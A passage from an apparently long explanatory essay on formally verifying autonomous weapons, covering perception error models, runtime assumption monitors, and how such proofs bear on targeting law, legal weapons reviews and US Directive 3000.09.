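|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.1 | 0.4 | 2% |
| 10% | 18.1 | 2.3 | 11% |
| 50% | 18.5 | 10.0 | 35% |
| All | 19.0 | 19.6 | 51% |

The confusion matrix is identical in all four rows. Taken alone, the second look recognises 95% of military vehicles and mislabels 2% of civilian ones, so engineers cannot tell which row applies by testing single images. They have to photograph the same vehicles twice, at the interval the drone will use, and count how often an error recurs. If most of the errors are ambulances with snow on their roofs, nearly all will recur, because the snow is still there five seconds later. A second look from another direction or with another kind of sensor might repeat fewer errors, but engineers would still have to test both looks on the same vehicles.

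### An aircraft that steers by camera

In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) applied this method to an experimental Boeing system that keeps an aircraft on the centre line of a taxiway. TaxiNet, a neural network with 24 layers, uses a camera image to estimate the aircraft's distance from the line and its angle to the line. A controller steers the aircraft based on these estimates, and the camera then takes the next image.

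The group divided the aircraft's position into five zones and its heading into three. They then counted TaxiNet's answers on 11,108 test images. These are the results for heading:

| True heading | Reported straight | Reported left | Reported right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 4,748 (67.5%) | 2,139 (30.4%) | 148 (2.1%) |
| Left | 91 (4.3%) | 2,010 (95.7%) | 0 |
| Right | 744 (37.7%) | 211 (10.7%) | 1,017 (51.6%) |

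TaxiNet identified the heading correctly in 70% of all the images, but in only about half of those in which the aircraft pointed right. The group suggests the camera's position may be responsible.

A perception error in this system is dangerous only if it makes the controller steer the wrong way at a critical moment, so the model includes the controller and a simplified version of the aircraft's movement. PRISM computes the probability that the aircraft ends up more than 8 metres from the line or turns more than 35 degrees away from it.

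With the published probabilities, an aircraft that starts on the line and points straight ahead has about a 1% chance of exceeding the 35-degree limit within two steps. Nearly all of this risk comes from one sequence. TaxiNet reports that the aircraft points left when it is straight, so the controller turns right. TaxiNet then reports "left" again, and the controller turns further right. The model treats errors as independent, like the looks at a vehicle. If something like a shadow made TaxiNet always repeat its first mistake about the heading, the chance would be about 9%.

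Păsăreanu and colleagues also added a run-time guard. They used a separate set of images to find patterns of activity inside the network that accompanied large errors, and made the system reject any image that produced such a pattern. The guard accepted 9,125 of the 11,108 test images. TaxiNet's heading accuracy on these was 76%, and the two-step risk in the model falls to about 0.4%.

When an image fails the check, the system takes another, and it gives up after ten failures in a row. In the model, each new image has the same 82% chance of passing, so the probability of ten consecutive failures is about 3 in 100 million. But they could easily happen in thick fog. This mistake in the model would be fairly harmless for a weapon, provided that giving up means holding fire.

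PRISM computed the answers to these questions in under a tenth of a second, even over 30 steps. Accounting for the limited number of test images was much harder. The tool that computed confidence intervals for the results could not handle more than four steps within two hours.

### Separate matrices for light and dark

The TaxiNet images came from both bright and dark conditions. In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) separated the two and found that the network estimated heading correctly in 91.25% of the bright images but only 53.87% of the dark ones. They built an error model for each condition and computed the worst-case risk of failure over two periods of 20 steps for an aircraft with at least a 90% chance of starting on the line and pointing straight ahead.

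| Light in the two periods | Probability of failure |
|---|---|
| Bright, bright | 3.0% |
| Bright, dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, bright | 36.8% |
| Dark, dark | 55.1% |
| One matrix for all images | 30.7% |

The single matrix overstates the risk in bright light tenfold and understates the risk in the dark by almost half. Watson and colleagues advise taking the absolute figures "with a grain of salt" because the model is highly simplified. The contrast between light and dark is more reliable, since it follows from a large measured difference in accuracy.

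They also derived a limit for cases in which nobody knows the order of conditions in advance. Suppose each period has a failure probability of at most ε, and an aircraft that gets through one period starts the next in a good enough state for the same limit to apply. The probability of failure over *k* periods is then at most:

1 − (1 − ε)<sup>*k*</sup>

The proof for TaxiNet uses ε = 0.306, which limits the risk to 52% over two periods and 84% over five. The real risk may be much lower. The limit holds for any sequence of bright and dark periods, but it would not cover smoke unless somebody had measured the network's errors in smoke.

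Results like these can help people decide when and where to use a system. In the same study, a simulated racing car had a 7% risk of failure on a circuit of four right turns and a 34% risk on a circuit of four left turns, so its designers might allow it to drive only clockwise. A commander could similarly restrict the imagined drone to daylight and open country if its measured errors were much rarer in those conditions.

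### Uncertainty about the error rates

The measured error rate of 2% comes from 20 errors in 1,000 test images, so a standard 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 1.2% to 3.1%. Across that range, the civilian share of the drone's attacks could be anywhere from about 1% to 5%, even if the two looks are independent.

Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, put such intervals into the model. The model checker uses the worst value within each interval, which produces a cautious estimate. Their example is a car that brakes when its object detector recognises an obstacle. The detector's performance varies with distance, so they divided the distance into ranges and gave each its own interval. They used a fitted curve to estimate how much performance changes within each range, and widened the intervals to allow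 for those changes.

They tested this in a driving simulator, with a car travelling at 20 metres per second and starting 50 metres from a stationary Toyota Prius. The car crashed in 330 of 500 runs, so the true chance of stopping safely was about 34%. They predicted this chance from 181,000 detection results collected in another 500 drives at a lower speed. The model with single measured rates never produced bounds that contained the true chance, at any distance-range width they chose. The conservative model's bounds always contained it, though they acknowledge that wide distance ranges made those bounds very loose.

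Their proof assumes that the true detection rate varies within each distance range by no more than the fitted curve does. They say this largely held in their tests and leave the theory for future work. The 181,000 results also came from only 500 drives. Neighbouring images from the same drive are probably very similar, so intervals that count each image as a separate trial may be too narrow.

More data of the same kind would narrow the intervals but would not make the model valid under other conditions. For example, more images of that Prius would not show how the detector responds to an ambulance in snow.

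### Testing whether a model fits a new place

Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) tried to measure this problem in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*. The work's sponsors included the munitions directorate of the US Air Force Research Laboratory. The method uses data from one environment to build a model with intervals for the error rates, and computes how safe the system is there. Engineers then collect data in a new environment and calculate the probability that the new error rates fall inside the old intervals. If this probability is high, they can apply the old safety result with corresponding confidence.

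In one experiment, a simulated robot had to reach a point whose position it could only estimate. In four data sets from the original environment, the robot always succeeded, and the confidence that the model fitted was between 0.65 and 0.78. The researchers then created ten changed environments by adding a constant error to the robot's estimates. The success rate dropped to 50.5% with the smallest error and 2.5% with the largest. The confidence was zero in all ten, so the method correctly rejected the old model.

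These were easy cases, because even the mildest change made the robot fail about half the time. Peper and colleagues left out smaller changes, which they could not clearly classify as inside or outside the model. A drone whose rate of false "military" reports rose from 2% to 4% would be a harder case, and that increase would matter a great deal on a road full of civilian vehicles.

The confidence figure is also a median over all the model's states, which the researchers chose because states with little data would otherwise dominate the result. But almost half the states could fit badly without affecting the figure, and in a weapon these might include "ambulance", since ambulances are rare. The researchers' formal guarantee uses a more cautious calculation than the median.

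The main obstacle to using the method in war is collecting the data. Someone has to establish what each vehicle in the new area really is, so that the system's estimates can be compared with the truth. An army might manage this on a road it controls, but would be very unlikely to behind enemy lines.

### What a battlefield does to the assumptions

Păsăreanu and colleagues explicitly assume that the kinds of images reaching the network do not change over time and that the test images are independent samples of them. They call relaxing these assumptions important future research. The calculations also assume that the model captures any tendency of errors to persist and that nobody chooses images to deceive the network.

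The assumption that test images resemble those in the field is likely to fail in war. Smoke, burnt-out vehicles and mud can change what the camera records, and armies may start using civilian lorries that no test set included. The mix of military and civilian vehicles also changes. If only one vehicle in 1,000 is military, about 31% of those classified as military in two independent looks are still civilian. Engineers can calculate this share in advance for any mix they can estimate, but they need images of smoke to work out its effect on a classifier.

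Persistent errors are a problem in peacetime too, and they are the easiest to deal with. A Markov chain can have separate states for ordinary vehicles and for vehicles that the classifier repeatedly misidentifies. Engineers then need enough pairs of test images to estimate how common the repeatedly misidentified vehicles are.

An enemy breaks the remaining assumption almost by definition. Suppose the enemy finds a paint pattern that makes the classifier report "military" 90% of the time, and puts it on 20 of the 980 civilian lorries to draw fire away from its own trucks. Even with independent looks, the drone attacks 20 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 16, of them. The civilian share of the vehicles attacked rises from 2% to 48%. The earlier confusion matrix could still describe the test accurately, since no vehicle in the test carried the pattern.

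Model checkers can represent an enemy as a series of free choices and compute the worst result those choices can produce. This worst case would be a useful limit if engineers knew every trick available to the enemy and how well each one worked. If they allow for every conceivable trick, the enemy can make every civilian vehicle look military, and the worst case is an attack on all of them.

The proof that the drone attacks only after two "military" reports survives all of this, but the calculated share of civilian vehicles does not.

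### Monitoring assumptions during a mission

Proofs without probabilities can also depend on assumptions about percepts. When Dennis and colleagues checked a car's cruise control, they allowed for a driver who brakes and accelerates at the same time. *Verifying and Validating Autonomous Systems* (Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues, 2018) excluded this case to make the check smaller, and used a monitor to detect it if it happened.

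They wrote the assumptions in a notation that describes which sequences of events may occur. Software uses this description to generate both the test environment for the model checker and a monitor that runs alongside the finished system. The monitor receives every change in the agent's percepts and every action. If an event doesn't fit the description, the monitor reports that the system has left the conditions covered by the proof. A person or a simpler backup system can then take over.

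For the cruise control, they assumed that the driver never presses both pedals together and accelerates only when it is safe. These assumptions reduced the check from 4,906 states to 1,677, and from about half an hour to 8 minutes 22 seconds. They then changed the program so that it no longer overrode the driver. The property they were checking, roughly that the car always eventually believes it is safe or brakes, now held only under the assumptions. In the simulator, accelerating in unsafe conditions could cause a crash, and the monitor recorded the violation as soon as the unsafe acceleration occurred.

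*Towards a Holistic Approach to Verification and Validation of Autonomous Cognitive Systems* (Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) added a more readable language for the assumptions and also tested the method on a simulated Mars rover. In the new version of the car example, the monitor took about half a millisecond per event, regardless of how long the run was. A drone flying at 50 metres per second would travel 2.5 centimetres in that time.

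The drone's engineers might assume that "hospital near" and "area clear" never arrive together. If they did, the monitor could make the drone hold fire. But the monitor only compares percepts with one another and with the assumptions, so it cannot check what is actually on the road. If the classifier reports an ambulance as a military vehicle twice and no other percept conflicts, the monitor cannot distinguish the error from a correct identification of an army truck. Ferrando and colleagues did not model noise and uncertainty in how beliefs form, which they left for future work. They also point out that a violated assumption is not necessarily dangerous, so a monitor may stop a mission unnecessarily.

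Later papers address the uncertainty. *Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information* (2024) is about monitors that cannot observe everything, and *A New Syntax and Semantics for Probabilistic Trace Expressions* (2026) adds probabilities to the monitors' notation.

*Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) derives the assumptions automatically. It checks that the system is safe with perfect perception, then computes the weakest assumption about perception that still guarantees safety. A monitor checks the network's outputs against this assumption at run time. This works well when an accident takes several steps, because the monitor may be able to interrupt a dangerous sequence early. But two false reports are enough for the drone to attack. To guarantee that no civilian vehicle is ever hit, a monitor with access only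 to the reports would have to forbid every attack, because any pair of "military" reports could be false.

Monitors can do more if they count events. On the original road, the drone's first look produces about 39 "military" reports per 1,000 vehicles. The second look should confirm about 18 of them if errors are independent, or about 29 if half of second looks repeat the first. A count of 29 would be good reason to doubt the 2% figure, even without checking any vehicles on the ground. The extra confirmations might also mean that more of the traffic is now military, so someone would still have to find out which explanation was right. If repeated errors were the cause, an armed drone would have attacked about ten civilian vehicles during the count, so the counting should take place on unarmed flights.

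## What a proof of the rules is worth to a commander or legal reviewer

Before anyone launches the imagined drone, its manufacturer might give the commander a certificate. It states that a model checker has proved one property: the drone never fires at a vehicle unless it believes the vehicle is military. The commander and a legal adviser then have to decide how far to rely on it. A sceptic would advise them to ignore it:

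1. Whether an attack is lawful depends on what it actually strikes.
2. The proof covers only what the decision layer believes.
3. Those beliefs come from a classifier that nobody has verified.
4. So the proof does not show that the drone's attacks will be lawful.

The conclusion is true, because nobody could infer from the certificate alone that the drone will attack lawfully. But the certificate may still be worth having, because the first premise is wrong about the law and the third is a bigger problem for some properties than for others.

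### How the law treats mistakes

An early draft of the First Additional Protocol included a duty to "ensure" that targets were military objectives. As Sari recounts, Britain objected that an absolute duty was unrealistic, and Belgium argued that precautions were an obligation of means, not of result. The states settled on a duty to do everything feasible. When Britain ratified the treaty in 1998, it declared that commanders necessarily decide based on the information reasonably available to them at the time.

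In the appeal of the Bosnian Serb leader Radovan Karadžić, international judges asked whether an attacker could reasonably have believed, on the information available, that an object was contributing to military action. A commander who bombs a warehouse because several good sources report shells inside has not necessarily broken the law if it turns out to contain grain. But a commander who bombs it without checking may well have broken the duty to verify, even if there are shells inside.

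The best argument for the proof's value is that if the legality of an attack depends on the information the attacker had, then attacking lawfully requires, in part, making decisions consistent with that information. A proof that the decision layer always does so is evidence that the system meets that part of the requirement.

In the case over the shelling of the Old Town of Dubrovnik, the defence suggested that enemy forces might have been inside the walls, but the judges found no credible intelligence to support this. If a drone fired without holding the belief "military" about its target, its commander would be in much the same position, with nothing to justify the choice of target. A proof of the rules excludes that possibility, as long as the drone runs the program that the engineers checked.

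### Whose information it is

The reply treats the drone's beliefs as if they were a person's, but the duty to verify falls on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". The British manual includes anyone with discretion over how to carry out the attack, from commanders-in-chief to single soldiers who open fire on their own initiative. A drone cannot answer to a court, and its belief that a vehicle is military results from people's choices about training images, thresholds and where to fly.

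When deciding to launch, the commander had test results, a description of the weapon and an estimate of the traffic on the road, but not the percept "target is a military vehicle". The legal question is whether that information made it reasonable to expect the drone's beliefs to be accurate enough. A proof about the rules provides almost no evidence on that question.

Sari divides target verification into four steps, and a model checker can contribute something to each:

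| Step | Example for the drone | What a model checker can prove |
|---|---|---|
| Gather information | Photograph the vehicle and consult the map | The drone always sends both requests before it fires |
| Assess its reliability | Find out how often the classifier is wrong | Nothing about error rates, but the drone always holds fire when two percepts conflict |
| Classify the target in law | Decide that army trucks are military objectives | The program applies this category as people wrote it |
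| Confirm the individual target | Make sure the vehicle in the sights is the one identified | The drone fires only at a vehicle whose own record includes "military" |

The last row covers an easy mistake, in which the programmer stores the belief "military" without recording which vehicle it refers to. Suppose the drone follows a tank and a lorry. It identifies the tank, turns its sights to the lorry and fires. Checking the property □(release(*v*) → B military(*v*)) for every vehicle *v* that the drone follows would expose the mistake. But if the two vehicles pass under a bridge and the tracking software swaps their records, the drone hits the lorry even though the property holds.

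The second row is the hardest to satisfy. The first precaution in the US Law of War Manual is to review the accuracy and reliability of the information about a target. Danish guidance states a preference for several independent types of information, and a manual on air and missile warfare instructs attackers to consider enemy disinformation. A commander who has the certificate but no measured error rates for this kind of road has skipped the review of accuracy and reliability.

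The legal presumption that a person is a civilian in case of doubt has a counterpart for objects that normally have a civilian use, such as houses and schools. The decision layer can apply these presumptions only if it learns about the doubt, and in the drone's original design it never receives the score. Designers could add a percept, "doubtful", for borderline scores and conflicting sensors, and require:

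□(release → ¬B doubtful)

The model checker can prove that the drone holds fire whenever it receives this percept. People still have to decide how uncertain the classifier must be before it sends the percept, and the classifier will not send it when it gives a wrong label with high confidence.

### From the program to the physical weapon

The second premise, that the proof covers only beliefs, understates the sceptic's case. In *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988), the philosopher James Fetzer argued that proofs about programs cannot guarantee how physical machines behave. People can prove things about an algorithm by logic alone because it is abstract, but a running program is a physical process that depends on chips, wiring and power. Only observation can show whether these behave as the proof assumes. Several computer scientists protested that Fetzer had misrepresented the aims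 of their field.

The drone's certificate assumes that the processor executes the program correctly and that the release mechanism stays closed until it receives a command. A short circuit could drop a bomb on a crew that the decision layer believes has surrendered, and the property □(release → ¬B surrendered) would still be true of the program. Engineers look for such faults by testing the hardware, often in heat, cold and vibration.

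Fetzer was right that no proof removes the need for these tests, but the same is true of all engineering calculations. A calculation cannot guarantee that a bridge will stand, since the steel may be flawed, yet an inspector would be alarmed if nobody had done one. Fetzer's argument is a good reason to reject the word "guarantee" on a certificate, but not to skip the proof.

Dennis and colleagues limit their guarantees to decisions, so they avoid the claim that Fetzer attacked. They rely on a separate analysis of the control system to establish what each command does, and point out that many of the systems that interest them already have control systems that people trust.

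Focusing the proof on decisions makes sense for a satellite, because its engineers have long experience with thrusters, but in a weapon with learned perception it leaves out the classifier, which is the greater risk.

### Which beliefs come from a classifier

The third premise is true of the label "military vehicle" but not of all the information the drone uses. The drone reads the time from a clock and its position from a navigation system, and it receives its authorisation in a signed message. These can fail too, but engineers understand their failures much better than a classifier's. Engineers can still test an unverified classifier by measuring its errors, and then calculate the resulting risk.

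The commander should therefore consider the certificate one property at a time:

| Proved property | What must also be true for the result in the world |
|---|---|
| Never fires when it believes the deadline has passed | The clock is right |
| Never fires when it believes it is outside the zone | The navigation system is right and nobody is jamming it |
| Never fires without believing that it has authorisation | Nobody has forged or replayed the message |
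| Never fires at a vehicle it does not believe is military | The classifier is right about this vehicle |
| Never fires at a crew it believes has surrendered | The perception layer recognises every kind of surrender |

For the first three rows, a proof combined with ordinary engineering tests can come close to showing what the weapon will do. The last two rows matter most for distinction, and for them most of the difficulty is in showing that the extra condition holds.

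### Critics of the ethical governor

The roboticist Noel Sharkey objected to automated distinction, arguing that robots lacked adequate sensing, that no definition of a civilian existed that programmers could turn into code, and that robots lacked the common sense to understand a battlefield. The treaty supports the second point, since it defines civilians only as people who do not belong to certain other groups. A model checker cannot help with any of these three problems. Sharkey's objection is strongest against weapons that target people and much weaker against those that attack only warships or active military radars.

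In *Killer Robots* (2007), Robert Sparrow argued that a just war requires somebody who can fairly take responsibility for deaths, and that a fully autonomous weapon leaves nobody who can. He reasoned that the programmer could not foresee the weapon's choices, the commander did not control them, and punishing the machine makes no sense. Andreas Matthias had described a similar "responsibility gap" in 2004 for machines that learn, because their makers and operators cannot predict how the machines will then behave.

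A rule layer partly answers this objection. Somebody wrote each rule and somebody approved it, and a model checker can show the approver in advance which percepts will lead to an attack. If the drone fires because a rule omits ambulances, people can trace the omission to the rule's author, so there is no gap in responsibility. The rules do not close that gap when the drone fires because its classifier mistook an ambulance for a truck. But somebody chose to send a weapon with known error rates to that road, and it seems fair to hold that person responsible for the choice, even though nobody could predict the particular mistake.

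Dennis and Fisher, who want engineers to state a proof's assumptions openly, would probably accept most of this. They disagree with the sceptics mainly about whether a result this limited is useful. That depends on what people do with the assumptions. A legal adviser who reads "assumes that the drone detects every hospital within 200 metres" can ask for evidence that it does, and advise against the launch if there is none.

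### What the proof contributes

A successful check rules out one class of fault, in which the weapon acts contrary to the information it has. Programmers make such mistakes, and simulation can miss them. The civil aircraft agent that kept an outdated fuel reading had passed its simulated flights.

Proving properties can also improve the orders. A model checker can expose two orders that conflict before a drone has to obey both. The proof's assumptions can become a test plan for the perception layer. Because the proof assumes □(hospital_near → B hospital_near), engineers need to measure how often the drone misses a hospital, not just its overall accuracy.

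After an attack goes wrong, the proof can help investigators find the cause. Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems*, argue that regulators sometimes need to know why a system acted as well as what it did. In their example, a car that breaks the speed limit may have a false belief about the limit, or it may be speeding deliberately because it believes this is the best way to avoid an accident, and the two cases need different remedies.

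Suppose the imagined drone destroys an ambulance, and investigators recover a log of its beliefs:

- **The log contains "military" and no prohibition.** The rules worked as written. Investigators should examine the classifier, its tests and the decision to fly there.
- **The log contains "surrendered" or "hospital near".** According to the proof, the checked program cannot fire in this state. The drone may have been running another version, the hardware may have failed, or the test environment may have left out something that happened.
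- **The log contains "area clear", but smoke covered the area.** Somebody defined that percept badly, or the software that produces it has a fault.

In the first case, investigators without a proof would also have to search the whole decision layer for a programming mistake. They also need a log they can trust. Each party may use the proof to shift blame: the rule writer to the classifier, the classifier's supplier to the road, and the commander to the certificate.

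### The trouble with the word "verified"

It is especially dangerous for a commander to rely on the certificate because "verified" has at least three meanings. In the laws of war, attackers verify a target by establishing that it is a military objective. In military procurement, verification is a broad programme of checks that a system meets its requirements. In computer science, formal verification is a proof about a program or a model of one. A weapon verified in the procurement or computer science sense can therefore attack a target that no one has established is a military objective, and an officer who hears "verified" in a briefing may not know which meaning applies.

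The crew that shot down the Tornado had learned to trust a system that misclassified it. Officers could come to trust a certified drone in the same way, especially if they have a minute to decide and a colleague says it is "mathematically proven". The proof might even increase the number of wrongful attacks if commanders rely on it to send the drone where they would otherwise have wanted a human to look first.

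The certificate would be clearer if it replaced "verified for compliance with the laws of war" with "We checked that the drone never fires when it has classified the crew as surrendered. We did not check whether it can detect a surrender." The measured error rates should be on the same page. Officers' training should include cases in which the rules work correctly and the drone still attacks an ambulance, so that they do not first learn of this possibility from an accident.

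### Directive 3000.09

The main US policy is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires "rigorous" verification of hardware and software and realistic tests, including tests against an adaptive enemy. It does not require formal proof, so a proof would be one piece of evidence among many.

Most new autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again before the armed forces field them. Some weapons are exempt, such as supervised systems that defend bases and ships against incoming missiles, but the imagined drone would need both approvals. Before development begins, the officials must confirm that the design and planned use account for risks to non-targets. The directive lists "target selection and engagement logic" as an example of what they should consider, and a proof about the decision layer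 fits most naturally here.

Another requirement translates well into temporal logic. A weapon must complete its attack within the time and area that its commander intended, or else end the attack or get further input from an operator before continuing. With "limit_passed" for either limit, the second half becomes:

□(release → (¬B limit_passed ∨ B operator_input))

The directive also makes a senior official responsible for "concrete, testable requirements" for the parts of a weapon that do not use AI. A hand-written rule layer could arguably count as one of these parts, and properties such as this are very concrete requirements. After a software change, testers must identify any new operating states, and they may have to retest the whole weapon if the change affects how the system moves between states. A model checker could help by listing the states that the old and new decision layers can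 reach.

But the U.S. Department of Defense directive defines failure for the whole weapon, and the causes it lists include decoys, jamming and unexpected situations as well as coding errors. An "unintended engagement" is a use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target. An attack on an ambulance that the classifier mistook for a truck fits this definition, even if the decision layer followed every rule. Reviewers who approved the drone based on its proof alone would have considered only some of the failures they must minimise under the directive.

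The directive also explains that minimising failure does not mean never engaging a target, so reviewers should ask for evidence that the drone fires when it should, as well as proofs of when it does not fire.

The future of these procedures is uncertain. On June 5, 2026, a presidential memorandum directed the department to update them. A week later, US Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the Secretary of Defense with concerns about a rapid update and asked how the department would reduce the risks if it compressed testing and verification. In September, *Winning by the Rules* (Wood and Hamilton, 2026) still described the senior review as a requirement before both development and fielding.

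The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that Congress must now be notified of any waiver and of any change to the directive. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and accountability problems of autonomous weapons.

According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), a draft defence bill from the Senate Armed Services Committee would write the policy's review process into law and specify criteria for verification and testing. Weapons would have to record their target selection data and logic, which would give investigators the belief log they need. The department would also collect reports of failures and near misses. However, the Pentagon's budget request would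 cut the office that oversees operational testing by two-thirds.

### Legal reviews and retrained classifiers

A weapons review under the laws of war is a separate process. Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol requires its parties to determine whether a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. The United States is not a party to it, but has reviewed its weapons as a matter of policy since 1974. Wood and Hamilton explain that the American legal review determines whether people could use the weapon lawfully, while testing establishes what the weapon can do.

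A proof could help a legal reviewer who wants to approve a weapon with conditions. Suppose the reviewer concludes that a drone is lawful against tanks in open desert but not against trucks in towns. A written condition works only if every future commander remembers it. If programmers add the condition to the decision layer, a model checker can prove that the drone never fires when its estimated position is outside the approved area. The reviewer would still need test results showing that the drone can tell tanks from other vehicles in the desert.

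Learned software makes reviews much harder to keep up to date. Wood and Hamilton point out that armed forces benefit from retraining their models on current battlefield data. But the tests a review requires can take longer than the provider needs to develop the next version. Even a small change to the training data can alter a model's behaviour in ways that are hard to detect.

Because the decision layer is separate from the classifier, the proof remains valid after the classifier is retrained, provided that the list of percepts and the decision layer stay the same. Only the evidence about perception goes out of date. If the new classifier can also report "pickup with a mounted gun", the engineers have to add this percept and run the checker again. The published checks on satellites and civil aircraft mostly took minutes or hours, so another run need not cause much delay.

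Reviewers may wrongly assume that an old review is still valid because the old proof is. A retrained classifier might recognise more trucks but also mistake more ambulances for trucks. The proof certificate would not change, but the drone would attack more ambulances. Wood and Hamilton propose that armed forces place legal and operational advisers inside defence companies, so that review runs alongside development. Those advisers could check each new set of error rates against the assumptions in the proof.

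### Scoring a weapon by simulated missions

After the ethical governor, Arkin worked with Wagner and other colleagues, in a DARPA-funded project, on a way to assess the whole weapon. *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems* proposes Autonomy Readiness Levels, which are meant to show testers, commanders and operators how far a weapon complies with the law and with further ethical standards in a particular use.

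The assessment starts from the claim that the weapon acts ethically. Nobody can prove this directly, so the group divides it into five claims, one for each of the Pentagon's principles for AI: responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. They keep dividing these claims until each is narrow enough for evidence to support it. They call the resulting network of claims and evidence an Ethics Knowledge Graph.

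Each of the five principles receives a number and sometimes a letter. For "responsible", 0 means the proposed use is illegal, and 1 means it meets the legal minimum, as a military lawyer defines it. Higher numbers represent percentage improvements over that minimum. The letters mark abilities that go beyond the law, such as A for Walzer's principle of double intention and B for acting with honour.

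Three components determine the final score:

| Component | What it measures | When testers score it |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical difficulty | How hard the mission is | Before the simulation |
| Ethical capability | What the weapon's design, abilities and test records support | Before the simulation |
| Ethical activity | How the weapon behaves in each simulated mission | During the simulation |

Arkin's group tested the original governor on a mission involving a convoy between a hospital, an apartment building and a taxi. In this example, software generates many versions of that mission, which might put the taxi closer or have the convoy moving. Testers record what the weapon senses, how it interprets the situation and how it decides whether to attack.

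Testing the governor in a simulator could correct a weakness of the original tests, which gave it accurate labels for everything in the scene. If the simulator produces realistic images that the weapon's own classifier has to interpret, perception errors will affect the score. If it only supplies labels, the thousands of new tests will have the same weakness as the originals.

A proof about the rules could contribute to the score for ethical capability, which uses records of testing and verification. It would also complement the simulations. Suppose the crew surrenders between aiming and release in one simulated mission in 10,000. A test of 3,000 missions has only about a 26% chance of including this case, whereas a model checker checks every case in its model, including this one. The simulations can show how often the drone misses a surrender, which the model checker cannot.

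Even if the weapon attacks no civilians in 3,000 independent simulated missions, it could still do so in as many as about one in 1,000 missions, at 95% confidence. That limit holds only if the simulated missions resemble real ones.

Arkin and colleagues describe the graph as under development and report no score for any weapon. They also do not explain how to calculate a percentage improvement over legal compliance. A weapon might score 3 because it causes less civilian harm than the law allows, but a lawyer would need to know how much less, and in which missions. A high score from simulations in open desert would be little help to a commander planning to use the same weapon in a market town.
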